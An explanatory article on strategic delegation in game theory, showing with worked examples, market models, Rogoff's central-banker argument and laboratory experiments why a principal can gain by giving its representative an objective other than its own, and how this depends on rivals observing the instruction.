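# Giving Agents Objectives Other Than Your Own in Games

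## What does it mean to give a representative an objective that is not your own?

In game theory, delegation means that one party, the principal, bears the consequences of a decision that another party, the representative, makes. The principal may be a person, a firm or a state, and the representative may be a manager, a negotiator or a computer program. A principal ordinarily wants its representative to share its aims. But sometimes it does better by its own standards when the representative pursues a different objective, because the other players anticipate what the representative will do and adjust to it. Economists have studied this mostly under the name of strategic delegation, with firms and their managers in mind. Computer scientists have more recently met the same problem in software that bids or trades for its users.

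### Some game theory

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome, and the player's utility function is the rule that assigns these numbers. Players have to guess the behaviour of people who are trying to guess theirs, unlike someone making an ordinary decision, such as a farmer choosing when to sow, who has to guess the weather, which does not depend on her plans.

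The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the deer, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare. In each cell below, the first number is the row hunter's payoff and the second is the column hunter's.

| | Deer | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Deer** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both hunters going for the deer is an equilibrium, and so is both going for hares, since a hunter who switched to the deer alone would get nothing. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no player worse off, and it is strict if at least one player gains. Moving from hares to deer is a strict Pareto improvement, but both going for hares is still an equilibrium. Working out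 which of several equilibria the players will reach is the problem of equilibrium selection, and game theorists have no generally accepted solution. A shared habit or a conversation beforehand may lead the hunters to choose the deer, but the table includes neither.

Other games are easier to solve because some of their actions are strictly dominated, meaning that another action does better whatever the other players do. A rational player never uses a strictly dominated action. The other players know this, so they can cross it out and study the smaller game that remains, in which more actions may be dominated. If only one combination of actions is left, it is the game's only Nash equilibrium. This method can't eliminate anything in the hunters' game, because each hunter does better by hunting the same animal as the other.

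### Instructions first, then play

Delegation adds a stage before the underlying game, called the instruction game, in which the principals choose what to tell their representatives. The representatives then act on those instructions in the underlying game.

Write u₁ for the true objective of principal 1, the utility function by which it judges outcomes, and u₁′ for the assigned objective, the utility function that its representative maximises. Principal 2 has u₂ and u₂′. The representatives' play leads to some outcome, which depends on what both of them are trying to maximise; call it a(u₁′, u₂′). Principal 1 then receives

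u₁( a(u₁′, u₂′) ).

The assigned objectives are inside the outer brackets because they determine the outcome, which the true objective outside the brackets then evaluates. The default instruction is u₁′ = u₁, or "do what is best for me".

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) applies the same structure to people who enter parameters into learning software. The programs maximise utility as the users declared it, while each user's welfare depends on the true parameters. Kolumbus and Nisan call the stage in which users choose what to declare the "meta-game", a common name for the instruction game. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), the principals might hire people and pay them according to u₁′ and u₂′, or deploy software agents whose goals are written into publicly verifiable programs.

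Doubling every payoff, or adding 10 to each, leaves a player's preferences unchanged, so u₁′ is a different objective from u₁ only if it ranks some outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, differently. Writing a(u₁′, u₂′) as a single definite outcome also assumes that the equilibrium selection problem is solved. When the underlying game has several equilibria, a principal may not know which one its instruction will lead to. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed "safe Pareto improvements" for this situation. These are changes that leave every principal at least as well off, however the representatives would have played.

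### The Simple Temptation Game

A small example from the paper avoids the difficulty because eliminating dominated actions solves the game completely. Two players each deploy a robot, and the robots share a resource. Player 1's robot can give in to temptation and grab as much of the resource as possible (T) or refrain (R). Player 2's robot manages the resource and can control access tightly (C) or leave it free (F).

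| True objectives | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Suppose first that both robots maximise their principals' true objectives.

1. Player 1's robot compares its rows. Against C, grabbing yields 1 and refraining 0. Against F, grabbing yields 5 and refraining 4. T strictly dominates R, so R goes.
2. Player 2's robot can work this out, so it looks only at the row for T. Control yields 2 there and free access 1, so F goes.
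3. The combination (T, C) is left, with payoffs (1, 2).

Both players would prefer (R, F), which gives each of them a payoff of 4. They cannot reach it because Player 2 has good reason to expect Player 1's robot to grab. Control is not a dominant action for Player 2, because if the robot refrains, free access gives Player 2 a payoff of 4 and control gives 0. Player 2's choice therefore depends on what they expect the robot to do.

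Now suppose Player 1 builds its robot to favor refraining, for example by adding 2 to the robot's utility whenever it plays R and leaving its utility otherwise unchanged. Player 2 changes nothing, and we assume for now that Player 2 sees what Player 1 has done.

| Assigned objectives | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **R** | 2, 0 | 6, 4 |

1. Player 1's robot compares its rows again. Against C, refraining now yields 2 and grabbing 1. Against F, refraining yields 6 and grabbing 5. R strictly dominates T, so T goes.
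2. Player 2's robot looks only at the row for R. Free access yields 4 and control 0, so C goes.
3. The combination (R, F) is left.

The robot scores 6, but 2 of those points come from the bonus for refraining, which is not part of Player 1's own objective. Under the players' true objectives, the result is (4, 4). Player 1 has gone from 1 to 4 by deploying a robot whose preferences differ from its own, and Player 2 has gone from 2 to 4 by responding to that robot. Any bonus above 1 would make the robot refrain, because grabbing beats refraining by exactly 1 in each column.

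Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves leave the robot's utilities unchanged and restrict it to R. The result is the same, and they point out that it would also be the same if Player 1 moved first and Player 2 responded. In a game this small, ordering the representative to take an action has the same effect as changing its objective. Changing the objective works better when the principal cannot say in advance which action is best and wants the representative to use its own judgement about everything except the one matter on which its objective should differ from the principal's.

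The instruction must also still be in force when the robot acts. (R, F) is not a Nash equilibrium under the players' true objectives, because when access is free, Player 1 gets 5 if its robot grabs and 4 if it plays R. If Player 1 could secretly restore the robot's old preferences just before it acted, Player 2 would have no reason to leave access free.

### Why the gain needs another player

Someone deciding alone cannot gain by giving a representative a different objective. Suppose Player 1 had no opponent, only a list of actions with known expected payoffs. A representative that maximises u₁ picks a*, the action with the highest u₁ on the list. A representative that maximises u₁′ picks some action a′, and u₁(a′) can at most equal u₁(a*).

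The same inequality holds in the Temptation Game as long as Player 2's action stays fixed. Refraining lowers Player 1's payoff by one unit whether Player 2 plays C or F. Player 1 gains from the instruction to refrain only because Player 2 switches from one action to the other.

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces the idea of distorting a player's objective back at least to Thomas Schelling's discussion of commitment. It divides the consequences into a direct effect, through the player's own actions, and an indirect effect, through everyone else's. At (T, C), Player 1 gets 1. If Player 1 switches to R while Player 2 still controls access, its payoff falls to 0, a direct loss of 1. When Player 2 then switches to free access, Player 1's payoff rises from 0 to 4, an indirect gain of 4. The net gain of 3 comes entirely from Player 2's response.

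Opponents' play depends partly on the program a user deploys, so giving that program the user's true objective may not be best. Kolumbus and Nisan describe why this is easy to miss. If every program ends up responding well to the others, the true objective seems obviously right because the program will then respond well on the user's behalf, but this reasoning treats the opponents' play as fixed.

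The claim about lone decision-makers assumes that the representative finds the best action for the objective it has. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, drops this assumption while holding the other side's play fixed. The most a principal can then gain by misdescribing its aims is the difference, in value to the principal, between what the representative does given an honest description and the best action that any other description would have led it to take. For example, a cautious bidding program might cap bids at 40 percent of the value its user reports, in an auction where the best bid is half the true value. The user should overstate the value by 25 percent, since 40 percent of 1.25 is one half. The false report helps because it corrects a defect in the program, without influencing the other bidders.

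A similar result holds for programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. According to *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sorg and colleagues showed that a designer who knows exactly which reward it wants may still do better to train the program on a different one, because the program can represent only some ways of behaving. In such cases, the altered objective at best matches the result of giving the true objective to a more capable representative. In the Temptation Game, the representative is already flawless, and the altered objective still earns the principal 3 units more than the default.

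### Three ways for the objectives to come apart

A gap between u′ and u can arise in three ways, and the arguments for and against it differ in each.

*One principal alters the objective for its own gain.* This happens in the Temptation Game, where Player 2 also gains, but only because of the particular payoffs. If Player 2's payoff at (R, F) were 1 instead of 4, free access would still be its best reply to a robot that refrains, since 1 is better than 0. The same instruction would then move the players from (1, 2) to (4, 1), so Player 1 would gain and Player 2 would lose. Several principals may also do this at once, with no guarantee that they will like the combined result.

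*All the principals alter their objectives jointly.* Each accepts a change on the condition that the others change too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so representatives that share their principals' objectives both defect and get 2 each. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a remedy due to Amartya Sen and Werner Raub, in which each principal tells its representative to prefer cooperating if and only if the other side cooperates. If both principals do this, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and the only Pareto-optimal one. If only one does, the other's representative still defects and the altered one defects in response, so neither principal can gain by making the change alone.

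*The representative differs from its principal by accident.* Nobody chose the gap for its strategic effect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study such gaps with several principals. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beachfront road, but if both cars pick the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road. The motorway strictly dominates, scoring 3 against 2 if the other car is there and 6 against 0 if it is not, so both cars take it, even if one passenger would have preferred the view. An accidental gap can still change how others behave,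 and it could even help the principal by luck.

All three differ from the usual principal–agent problem in economics, in which the representative already has unwelcome aims of its own. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper on the economics prize for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, that problem arises when the employee's interests clash with the employer's and the employer cannot fully observe what the employee does. The employer therefore uses pay to bring the employee's aims closer to its own, whereas Player 1 in the Temptation Game starts with a perfectly loyal robot and gives it different aims. Oesterheld and Conitzer accordingly assume throughout that representatives have no conflicting incentives.

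In practice, contracts can make it hard to separate conflicts of interest from accidental mismatches. In Holmström's work on jobs with many tasks, a manager whose bonus depends on short-term cash flow may neglect the company's long-term health, even if the manager had no such inclination before signing. In that case, the employer tried to fix a conflict of interest and accidentally created a mismatch through the objective it assigned.

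## Why can a representative with the wrong objective earn its principal more?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a perfectly rational player may have good reason to appoint an irrational agent. *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) credits him as the first to treat delegation as a commitment, a step that fixes how a player will behave later and that the other players learn of before they choose. For example, a government that dreads war may struggle to convince an enemy that it would fight over a distant border, but it will be more convincing if it hands the decision to someone who clearly would. *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) quotes Schelling's example of "conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation".

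In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling mentions serious Cold War proposals to put nuclear weapons directly at the disposal of German troops. Advocates reasoned that the Germans would be less reluctant than the Americans to use the weapons early in a war, and that Soviet leaders knew this. But if the threat failed to deter the Soviets, the German troops might use the weapons when the Americans would have wanted to hold back.

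### Paying a manager to sell too much

Economists applied the idea to oligopolies, markets with only a few sellers. John Vickers and Chaim Fershtman each published a model in 1985. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* followed in 1987. The owners in these models care only about profit, but they hire managers whose pay can also depend on output (in the 1985 models) or sales revenue (in the 1987 models).

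In Fershtman and Judd's version, the manager tries to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue,

where the owner chooses the weight α. The owner can adjust the fixed part of the salary so that the manager always expects to earn the going wage, so changing α does not make the manager more expensive. Profit is revenue minus cost, so the expression above equals revenue minus α × cost. A manager with α = 0.75 therefore behaves like a profit maximiser who believes that each unit costs three quarters of what it really costs. Call this the perceived cost, k.

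Suppose two firms make the same product at a true cost of 1/2 per unit. Each manager chooses a quantity, q₁ or q₂, and the market price is 1 − Q, where Q = q₁ + q₂. Economists call this Cournot competition.

*Both managers maximise profit.* Firm 1 earns (1 − q₁ − q₂ − 1/2)q₁, which is largest when

q₁ = 1/4 − q₂/2.

This is firm 1's best reply. For each extra unit that firm 2 produces, firm 1 cuts its own output by half a unit. Firm 2's best reply has the same form. Both firms play best replies only when each produces 1/6 of a unit. The price is then 2/3, and each firm earns 1/6 per unit on 1/6 of a unit, or 1/36.

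If only owner 1 changes the contract, firm 2's manager still plays q₂ = 1/4 − q₁/2. Substituting this response into firm 1's profit gives (1/4 − q₁/2)q₁, which is highest at q₁ = 1/4. Firm 2 then produces 1/8. A manager who perceives a cost of k produces (1 − k − q₂)/2, so owner 1 can get firm 1's manager to produce 1/4 by setting k = 3/8, which means α = 0.75. The price falls to 5/8. Firm 1 earns 1/32, up from 1/36, and firm 2 earns 1/64.

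Economists call 1/32 the first-mover or Stackelberg payoff, because firm 1 would earn the same if it committed to an output before firm 2 chose. Here the two managers choose simultaneously, and firm 1 commits through its manager's contract instead. This works only if firm 2's manager knows about the contract. A firm that enters a false cost of 3/8 into a learning program is trying to do the same thing.

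As in the Temptation Game, the gain comes entirely from the other side's response. If firm 2 kept producing 1/6, the extra output would lower firm 1's profit from 1/36 to 1/48.

*Both owners change the contract.* If firm 2's manager perceives a cost of k₂, the same reasoning shows that owner 1 wants an output of k₂/2. When the managers respond to each other, firm 1 produces (1 − 2k₁ + k₂)/3. Setting these equal gives owner 1's best choice,

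k₁ = 1/2 − k₂/4.

Owner 2 faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both choose k = 2/5, which means a weight of 0.8 on profit and 0.2 on revenue. Each firm produces 1/5, the price is 3/5, and each earns 1/50.

The last column below shows what the goods are worth to customers minus what they pay, which is Q²/2 in this market.

| Who changes the contract | Outputs | Price | Profits | Customers' gain |
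|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36, 1/36 | 1/18 |
| Owner 1 | 1/4, 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32, 1/64 | 9/128 |
| Both owners | 1/5, 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50, 1/50 | 2/25 |

When both owners distort their managers' pay, they lose 7/450 between them and their customers gain 11/450. The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is easiest to see if each owner can offer only a pure profit contract or the 80–20 mix. Here are their profits, in units of 1/1800:

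| | Profit only | 80–20 mix |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit only** | 50, 50 | 32, 56 |
| **80–20 mix** | 56, 32 | 36, 36 |

The mix is better for each owner whatever the other does, but both would prefer to be in the top left cell.

Owner 1 could also get 1/32 by ordering the manager to produce 1/4. Fershtman and Judd saw that this raises a problem for their model. If owners can issue fixed orders and know exactly what demand will be, there is another equilibrium in which both order 1/6. A manager under orders doesn't react to the rival manager's contract, so the rival owner gains nothing by distorting that contract. Both owners earn more in this equilibrium, and Fershtman and Judd accept that it would then be the more natural one to expect.

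They answer that owners write contracts before they know what demand and costs will be. Owners therefore want a manager who can respond to the market, and a manager with that freedom will also respond to the rival. But uncertainty about costs also makes distorting the manager's objective less attractive, because no single weight suits every case. If the two firms' costs in this example varied independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of their mean, the equilibrium weight on profit would rise from 0.80 to about 0.82.

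More competitors eventually weaken the effect as well. With ten firms in this market, the weight on profit is about 0.91, and it approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. A monopolist also chooses a weight of 1, because it has no rival to influence. We would therefore expect managers to have distorted incentives mainly in markets with a few firms.

### When firms compete on price

Now let the two firms sell similar but not identical products and choose prices. Each sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and a unit still costs 1/2. A manager who perceives a cost of k₁ charges

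p₁ = (1 + k₁)/2 + p₂/4.

The plus sign in front of p₂ means that a firm raises its price when its rival does. If both managers maximise profit, each charges 1, sells 1/2 and earns 1/4.

Owner 1 now wants a manager who charges more than the profit-maximising price. Raising p₁ to 1.036 while the rival stayed at 1 would reduce firm 1's profit from 0.250 to 0.249. But the rival responds by raising its own price to 1.009, which brings some customers back to firm 1 and raises its profit to 0.251. The owner gets the manager to charge the higher price by putting a weight above 1 on profit and a negative weight on revenue, which penalises sales.

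| Who changes the contract | Prices | Sales | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.250, 0.250 |
| Owner 1 | 1.036, 1.009 | 0.469, 0.509 | 0.251, 0.259 |
| Both owners | 1.045, 1.045 | 0.477, 0.477 | 0.260, 0.260 |

Both owners now gain, and customers pay about 4.5 percent more and buy less. In equilibrium the weights are about 1.14 on profit and −0.14 on revenue. When only owner 1 changes the contract, firm 2 gains more than firm 1, because it benefits from firm 1's higher price while barely raising its own. Each owner would rather the other made the bigger sacrifice, but either can gain without the other's agreement.

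### With the rival or against it

Economists call the firms' choices strategic substitutes if one firm's best reply is to do less when the other does more, as with the quantities above, and strategic complements if its best reply is to do more, as with the prices. An owner competing on quantity has its manager produce more so that the rival will produce less, while an owner competing on price has its manager charge more so that the rival will charge more too. Owners therefore reward aggression when the choices are substitutes and restraint when they are complements. Sklivas likewise found that delegation brought quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

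The best objective to give a representative depends on how the rival's representative will respond. Fershtman and Judd imagine a market in which firm 1 sets its price while firm 2, for technical reasons, fixes its quantity. Owner 1 rewards its manager for overproduction to make firm 2 cut its output, while owner 2 may reward high prices and low output to encourage firm 1 to keep prices up. The reasoning also applies to other choices, such as advertising. If a firm's advertising makes its rivals advertise less, its owner should reward advertising beyond what it directly earns.

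### Relative profit and market share

An owner can add terms other than revenue to a manager's contract. In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001), managers maximise their own firm's profit plus θ times the rival's profit. A manager wants the rival to do well if θ is positive and badly if it is negative.

Take the same demand as in the price example, but let production cost nothing. If the managers set prices, each owner chooses θ = 1/3. If they set quantities, each owner chooses θ = −1/5. Both cases lead to the same outcome:

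| | Price | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers set prices, θ = 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Owners choose θ, either kind of competition | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.469 |
| Managers set quantities, θ = 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.480 |

Without delegation, price setters compete harder than quantity setters. The owners' contracts soften the price setters and toughen the quantity setters until they behave identically. Miller and Pazgal proved that this holds well beyond the linear example, provided that an owner can get a quantity setter to behave in any way it could get a price setter to behave. Whether delegation makes a market more competitive therefore depends on whether firms set prices or quantities. In the linear example, the final price of 0.75 is higher than it would be without delegation if firms set prices, and lower if they set quantities.

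Relative-profit contracts also make the owners' dilemma milder in the first example, where price is 1 − Q and cost is 1/2. *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues, 2016) derives formulas under which each owner would choose θ = −1/3. Each firm would then earn 3/128, or 0.0234, compared with 0.0200 under revenue contracts and 0.0278 with no distortion. A manager who wants to beat the rival as well as earn a profit cuts output by a third of a unit for each extra unit the rival produces, compared with half a unit for a manager paid on profit and revenue. The rival's owner therefore has less to gain from pushing for more output.

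The choice of contract can give one owner the full first-mover advantage. If firm 1's owner uses a relative-profit contract and firm 2's owner uses a revenue contract, firm 1's owner sets θ = −1, so that the manager maximises the difference between the firms' profits. That manager produces 1/4 whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2's owner can't influence this decision and goes back to rewarding profit alone. The firms then earn profits of 1/32 and 1/64, as they would if firm 1 moved first.

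Ritz found a similar advantage in contracts that reward market share. These contracts still leave the owners in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a less severe one than revenue contracts do. General Motors and Ford both reported in 2004 that market share affected executive bonuses, and Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch listed it among the factors that determined pay. In June 2005, General Motors was giving buyers discounts that averaged $7,032 per vehicle. Ritz connects the squeeze on car makers' profits to these incentives but calls the evidence selective. A bonus for market share also does not show that a board wanted to influence its rivals.

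Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, worry about price-setting firms whose managers' contracts put a positive weight on rivals' profits. These contracts have the same effect as if the firms owned shares in each other. They also lead to a price that patient firms could otherwise sustain by threatening a price war against anyone who undercut it. Because each owner chooses the contract independently, regulators have no secret agreement to uncover, so Delbono and Lambertini argue that antitrust authorities should look at the contracts themselves. They cite Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick, who found that American executives' pay tended to rise with their rivals' profits, even in industries where the theory implies it should fall.

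Regulators would need to be careful about which contracts they restrict. A negative weight on a rival's profit makes quantity-setting firms produce more, which benefits customers. In *Strategic Delegation in Two-Sided Platforms*, Pan (2026) finds that restricting asymmetric incentive contracts in asymmetric markets can free the owners of competing platforms from their dilemma but harm consumers and reduce total welfare.

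### A central banker who hates inflation

A principal doesn't have to write an unusual contract if it can appoint someone who already has the right bias. Kenneth Rogoff applied this to monetary policy in 1985, when he asked why a government might want a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

In a simplified version of the argument, workers and employers first agree on wages, based on the inflation they expect. Some shock then raises or lowers output, and finally the central banker chooses the rate of inflation. Inflation higher than people expected makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more and output rises. Measure everything in percentage points, and let

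output = inflation − expected inflation + shock,

where zero output means the normal level and the shock averages zero. The government would like no inflation and output of 2, so it wants to minimise

inflation² + (output − 2)².

It appoints a banker who minimises w × inflation² + (output − 2)². If w = 1, the banker shares the government's objective. If w is larger, the banker cares more about inflation. Once wages are fixed, the banker's best choice is

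inflation = (expected inflation + 2 − shock) / (1 + w).

Wage setters can work this out in advance, so they expect inflation of 2/w. A banker who shares the government's objective (w = 1) produces average inflation of 2, but average output stays at zero because nobody is surprised. A banker with w = 3 produces average inflation of only 2/3, and average output is still zero. The government therefore does better by its own standards with a banker who does not share its objective.

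A banker who cares only about inflation would be too extreme a choice, because they would not offset shocks at all. A banker with w = 1 offsets half of each shock, and one with w = 3 offsets a quarter. If the shocks have a variance of 4, the government's expected loss is 10 with w = 1 and about 6.9 with w = 3, and it approaches 8 as w grows without limit. Rogoff likewise concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation more weight than society does, but not infinite weight.

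The wage setters correspond to the rival manager here, because the government gains by changing what they expect. The appointment must stay in force, like Player 1's instruction to the robot, because once wages were fixed, the government would be tempted to overrule the banker and raise output with unexpected inflation.

### Do people delegate this way?

*Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) tested the quantity-setting model with 72 students in Berlin, who played owners and managers in pairs of competing firms. Price was 60 minus total output, and production was free. In each of 15 "years", owners chose between a contract based only on profit and one with a sales bonus. Everyone saw the contracts, and then the managers chose outputs. If all players were rational and self-interested, both owners would offer the bonus and each firm would produce 24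 units, compared with 20 under pure profit contracts.

The owners usually chose not to offer the bonus. They offered it 18 percent of the time when the same two firms met throughout, and 16 percent when the computer rematched firms each year. In a third version, with annual rematching and only one output decision a year, they offered it 27 percent of the time. In the second version, no owner offered the bonus in the last five years.

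The managers' behaviour explains much of this. When only one manager had a bonus, that manager should have produced 28 units and the other should have cut back to 16. On average, managers without a bonus produced between 20.6 and 23.0 units, and those with one between 23.9 and 26.3. Huck and colleagues suggest that the disadvantaged managers disliked earning less than their rivals and gave up some of their own pay to hold them back. Given how the managers played, the profit contract was the better choice for an owner whatever the other owner did, and the owners may have learned this.

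In *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, Du, Ye and Heywood (2013) ran a related test in which a private firm competed with a public one. Owners gave sales roughly the predicted weight when robots played the managers, but when people played the managers, owners did so only after practising with robots.

Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues gave owners more freedom by letting them choose whether a contract combined profit with revenue or with relative profit, and how to weight the two measures. The 144 participants played 50 rounds. Owners chose relative profit 72 percent of the time, and the share rose from under 40 percent in the first round to nearly 90 percent in the last. They based pay on profit alone in only 4 to 6 percent of cases.

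The owners' choice of relative profit fits the theory well, but the weights they chose are weaker evidence. Owners could put any weight from 0 to 1 on profit, so an owner who meant to reward only profit could err only by setting the weight too low, which would have looked like deliberate aggression. The average weights were between 0.47 and 0.62, close to the middle of the range, which is also where careless choices would average. The predicted weight when both owners used revenue contracts was 0.2.

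Potters and Yang avoided this problem by letting principals err in either direction. Each principal gave its agent an objective that put a weight λ between 0 and 2 on its own payoff and 1 − λ on the other principal's. With λ = 1, the agent shares the principal's objective. A higher λ makes the agent competitive, and a lower λ makes it cooperative. The 180 participants played a game with either strategic substitutes or strategic complements.

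| | Predicted λ | Average λ | Principals' payoff if nobody distorts | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 1.4 | 1.38 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Complements | 0.6 | 1.19 | 44.4 | 67.2 | 44.6 |

With substitutes, the principals made their agents aggressive almost exactly as predicted, and ended up worse off than if nobody had distorted their agents' objectives. Some agents retaliated against aggressive rivals, as in Berlin, but not enough to make aggression clearly unprofitable. With complements, the principals should have made their agents cooperative, which should have helped both principals, but they did the opposite. Potters and Yang point out that these agents were already more cooperative than their incentives implied, so the principals had less to gain by encouraging cooperation. Given how the agents responded, the best λ would have been about 1.10,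 not 0.6.

Evidence from real companies also supports this, but it is harder to interpret because pay may shape competition as well as respond to it. Potters and Yang describe work by Simi Kedia, who found that executives' pay depended more on sales, and less on profit, in industries with strategic substitutes than in those with strategic complements. They also describe a 2018 paper by Matthew Bloomfield on industries where firms compete on quantity. Bloomfield found that revenue-based pay was more common where a few firms dominated the market, but only after regulators required companies to disclose how they paid their executives.

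## Must the other side see the instruction?

Player 1's instruction to its robot worked in the Temptation Game because Player 2 saw it. Suppose instead that Player 1 programs the robot in private, and Player 2 has to choose between control (C) and free access (F) without knowing what the program contains. In true payoffs, the instruction game is then:

| | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave the robot alone, so it grabs** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
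| **Secretly give it a bonus for refraining** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

This is the original game with new labels on the rows. Leaving the robot alone strictly dominates, and Player 2 can work that out, so the outcome is again (1, 2). Merely announcing a bonus would not help, since Player 1 wants Player 2 to believe in the bonus whether or not the robot has one.

The same reasoning applies to other secret instructions in games where both sides act at once. Player 2's action cannot depend on an instruction that Player 2 never sees, so Player 1 is effectively deciding alone and does best by giving a competent representative the true objective.

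Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved a general theorem that if contracts are secret, a game played through agents has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game the principals would play themselves. For the theorem to apply, some contract must exist that solves the ordinary problems of employing someone, such as getting them to work hard, and the principal and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Everyone must also know that both conditions hold.

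This is a problem for the models of managers' pay. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that secret delegation cannot change the outcome of a game with only one Nash equilibrium. The Cournot market has only one, so with secret contracts each firm goes back to producing 1/6. Koçkesen and Ok add that outsiders cannot see the contracts in most real transactions.

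Katz also thought the two conditions would typically fail. When they do, a clause that an employer includes only to motivate an agent or share risk with them can also commit the agent. For example, if salespeople make no effort without a commission, a rival who has never seen their contracts can still guess that they include one, and will expect hard selling.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

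When players move in turn, some Nash equilibria rest on threats that a rational player would not carry out. Game theorists usually discard these equilibria and keep the subgame perfect ones, in which every player's strategy remains rational at every point in the game. Secret delegation can bring back some of the discarded equilibria.

In Koçkesen and Ok's example, Player 1 makes Player 2 a low or high offer. If Player 2 accepts the low offer, Player 1 gets $5 and Player 2 gets $1. The high offer reverses these amounts. If Player 2 refuses either offer, both get nothing. Player 2 would rather have $1 than nothing, so Player 1 makes the low offer.

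Suppose Player 2 hires an agent to answer the offer, and Player 1 sees the agent but not the contract. A tough contract pays the agent only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays the agent for accepting either. If Player 1 expects a tough contract, they make the high offer, the agent accepts it, and Player 2 gets $5 minus the cost of the agent. The agent never has to refuse anything, and it would accept the high offer under either contract, so Player 2 has no reason to switch secretly to the weak one. In the Temptation Game, by contrast, Player 1 would secretly withdraw the instruction, because the robot has to actually refrain, which lowers Player 1's payoff by one unit.

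In another equilibrium, Player 2 doesn't hire an agent because Player 1 would assume that any agent had a weak contract. A one-in-five chance of a weak contract makes the low offer as good as the high one for Player 1. Koçkesen and Ok find this equilibrium unreasonable because agents cost money, and an agent with a weak contract only does what Player 2 would have done anyway. Player 1 should therefore infer from the agent's presence that the contract is tough. Inferring a player's hidden choices from a costly step they have already taken is called forward induction.

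Their theorems cover finite two-player games in which players see all earlier moves and there is a single subgame perfect outcome. One player can delegate, the other can see whether they have, and nobody can renegotiate. If the cost of delegating is low enough, the first player can obtain, before that cost, any Nash equilibrium payoff at least as good as their payoff without delegating, as long as the other player's strategy in that equilibrium is rational at every point. If players also reason in roughly the way just described, the first player will delegate whenever one of these payoffs is strictly better. In a market where one firm chooses its output first, the follower generally gains from using an agent but the leader does not.

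In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) also found cases where secret delegation helps. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent an incentive scheme or a complete set of instructions, whether the players may meet again, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

The experimental evidence is less encouraging. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play a similar game of offers and replies, and found that responders received a smaller share when they delegated under contracts the proposer couldn't see. Proposers thought delegates would be more willing to accept tough offers, much as if they expected weak contracts. Koçkesen and Ok reply that the experiment does not test their theory, because it allowed different contracts and the delegating player could not choose to play in person. Without that choice, the proposer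 can't infer anything from the presence of an agent.

### Seeing the instruction imperfectly

A rival may be fairly sure of an instruction but not certain. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that a first mover loses its advantage if the rival observes its choice with even slight error. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example. Firm 1 chooses an output, and firm 2 either cuts its own output to make room (gives way) or does not (stands firm). The payoffs rank the outcomes in the same order as in the Cournot market.

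| | Give way | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Large output** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Moderate output** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, moderate output is firm 1's dominant strategy, firm 2 stands firm, and each gets 4. If firm 2 sees firm 1's choice before making its own, firm 1 chooses the large output and firm 2 gives way, so firm 1 gets 5 and firm 2 gets 2.

Now suppose firm 2 receives a report of firm 1's choice that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If firm 2 is sure that firm 1 chose the large output, it will treat a report of moderate output as a mistake and still give way. But then firm 1 can choose the moderate output and get 6. So there is no equilibrium in which firm 1 chooses the large output for certain.

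Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, state Bagwell's theorem for games in which the second player has a single best reply to each action of the first. However small the noise, the game with noise has the same equilibria in pure strategies (those that leave nothing to chance) as the game in which both players move at once.
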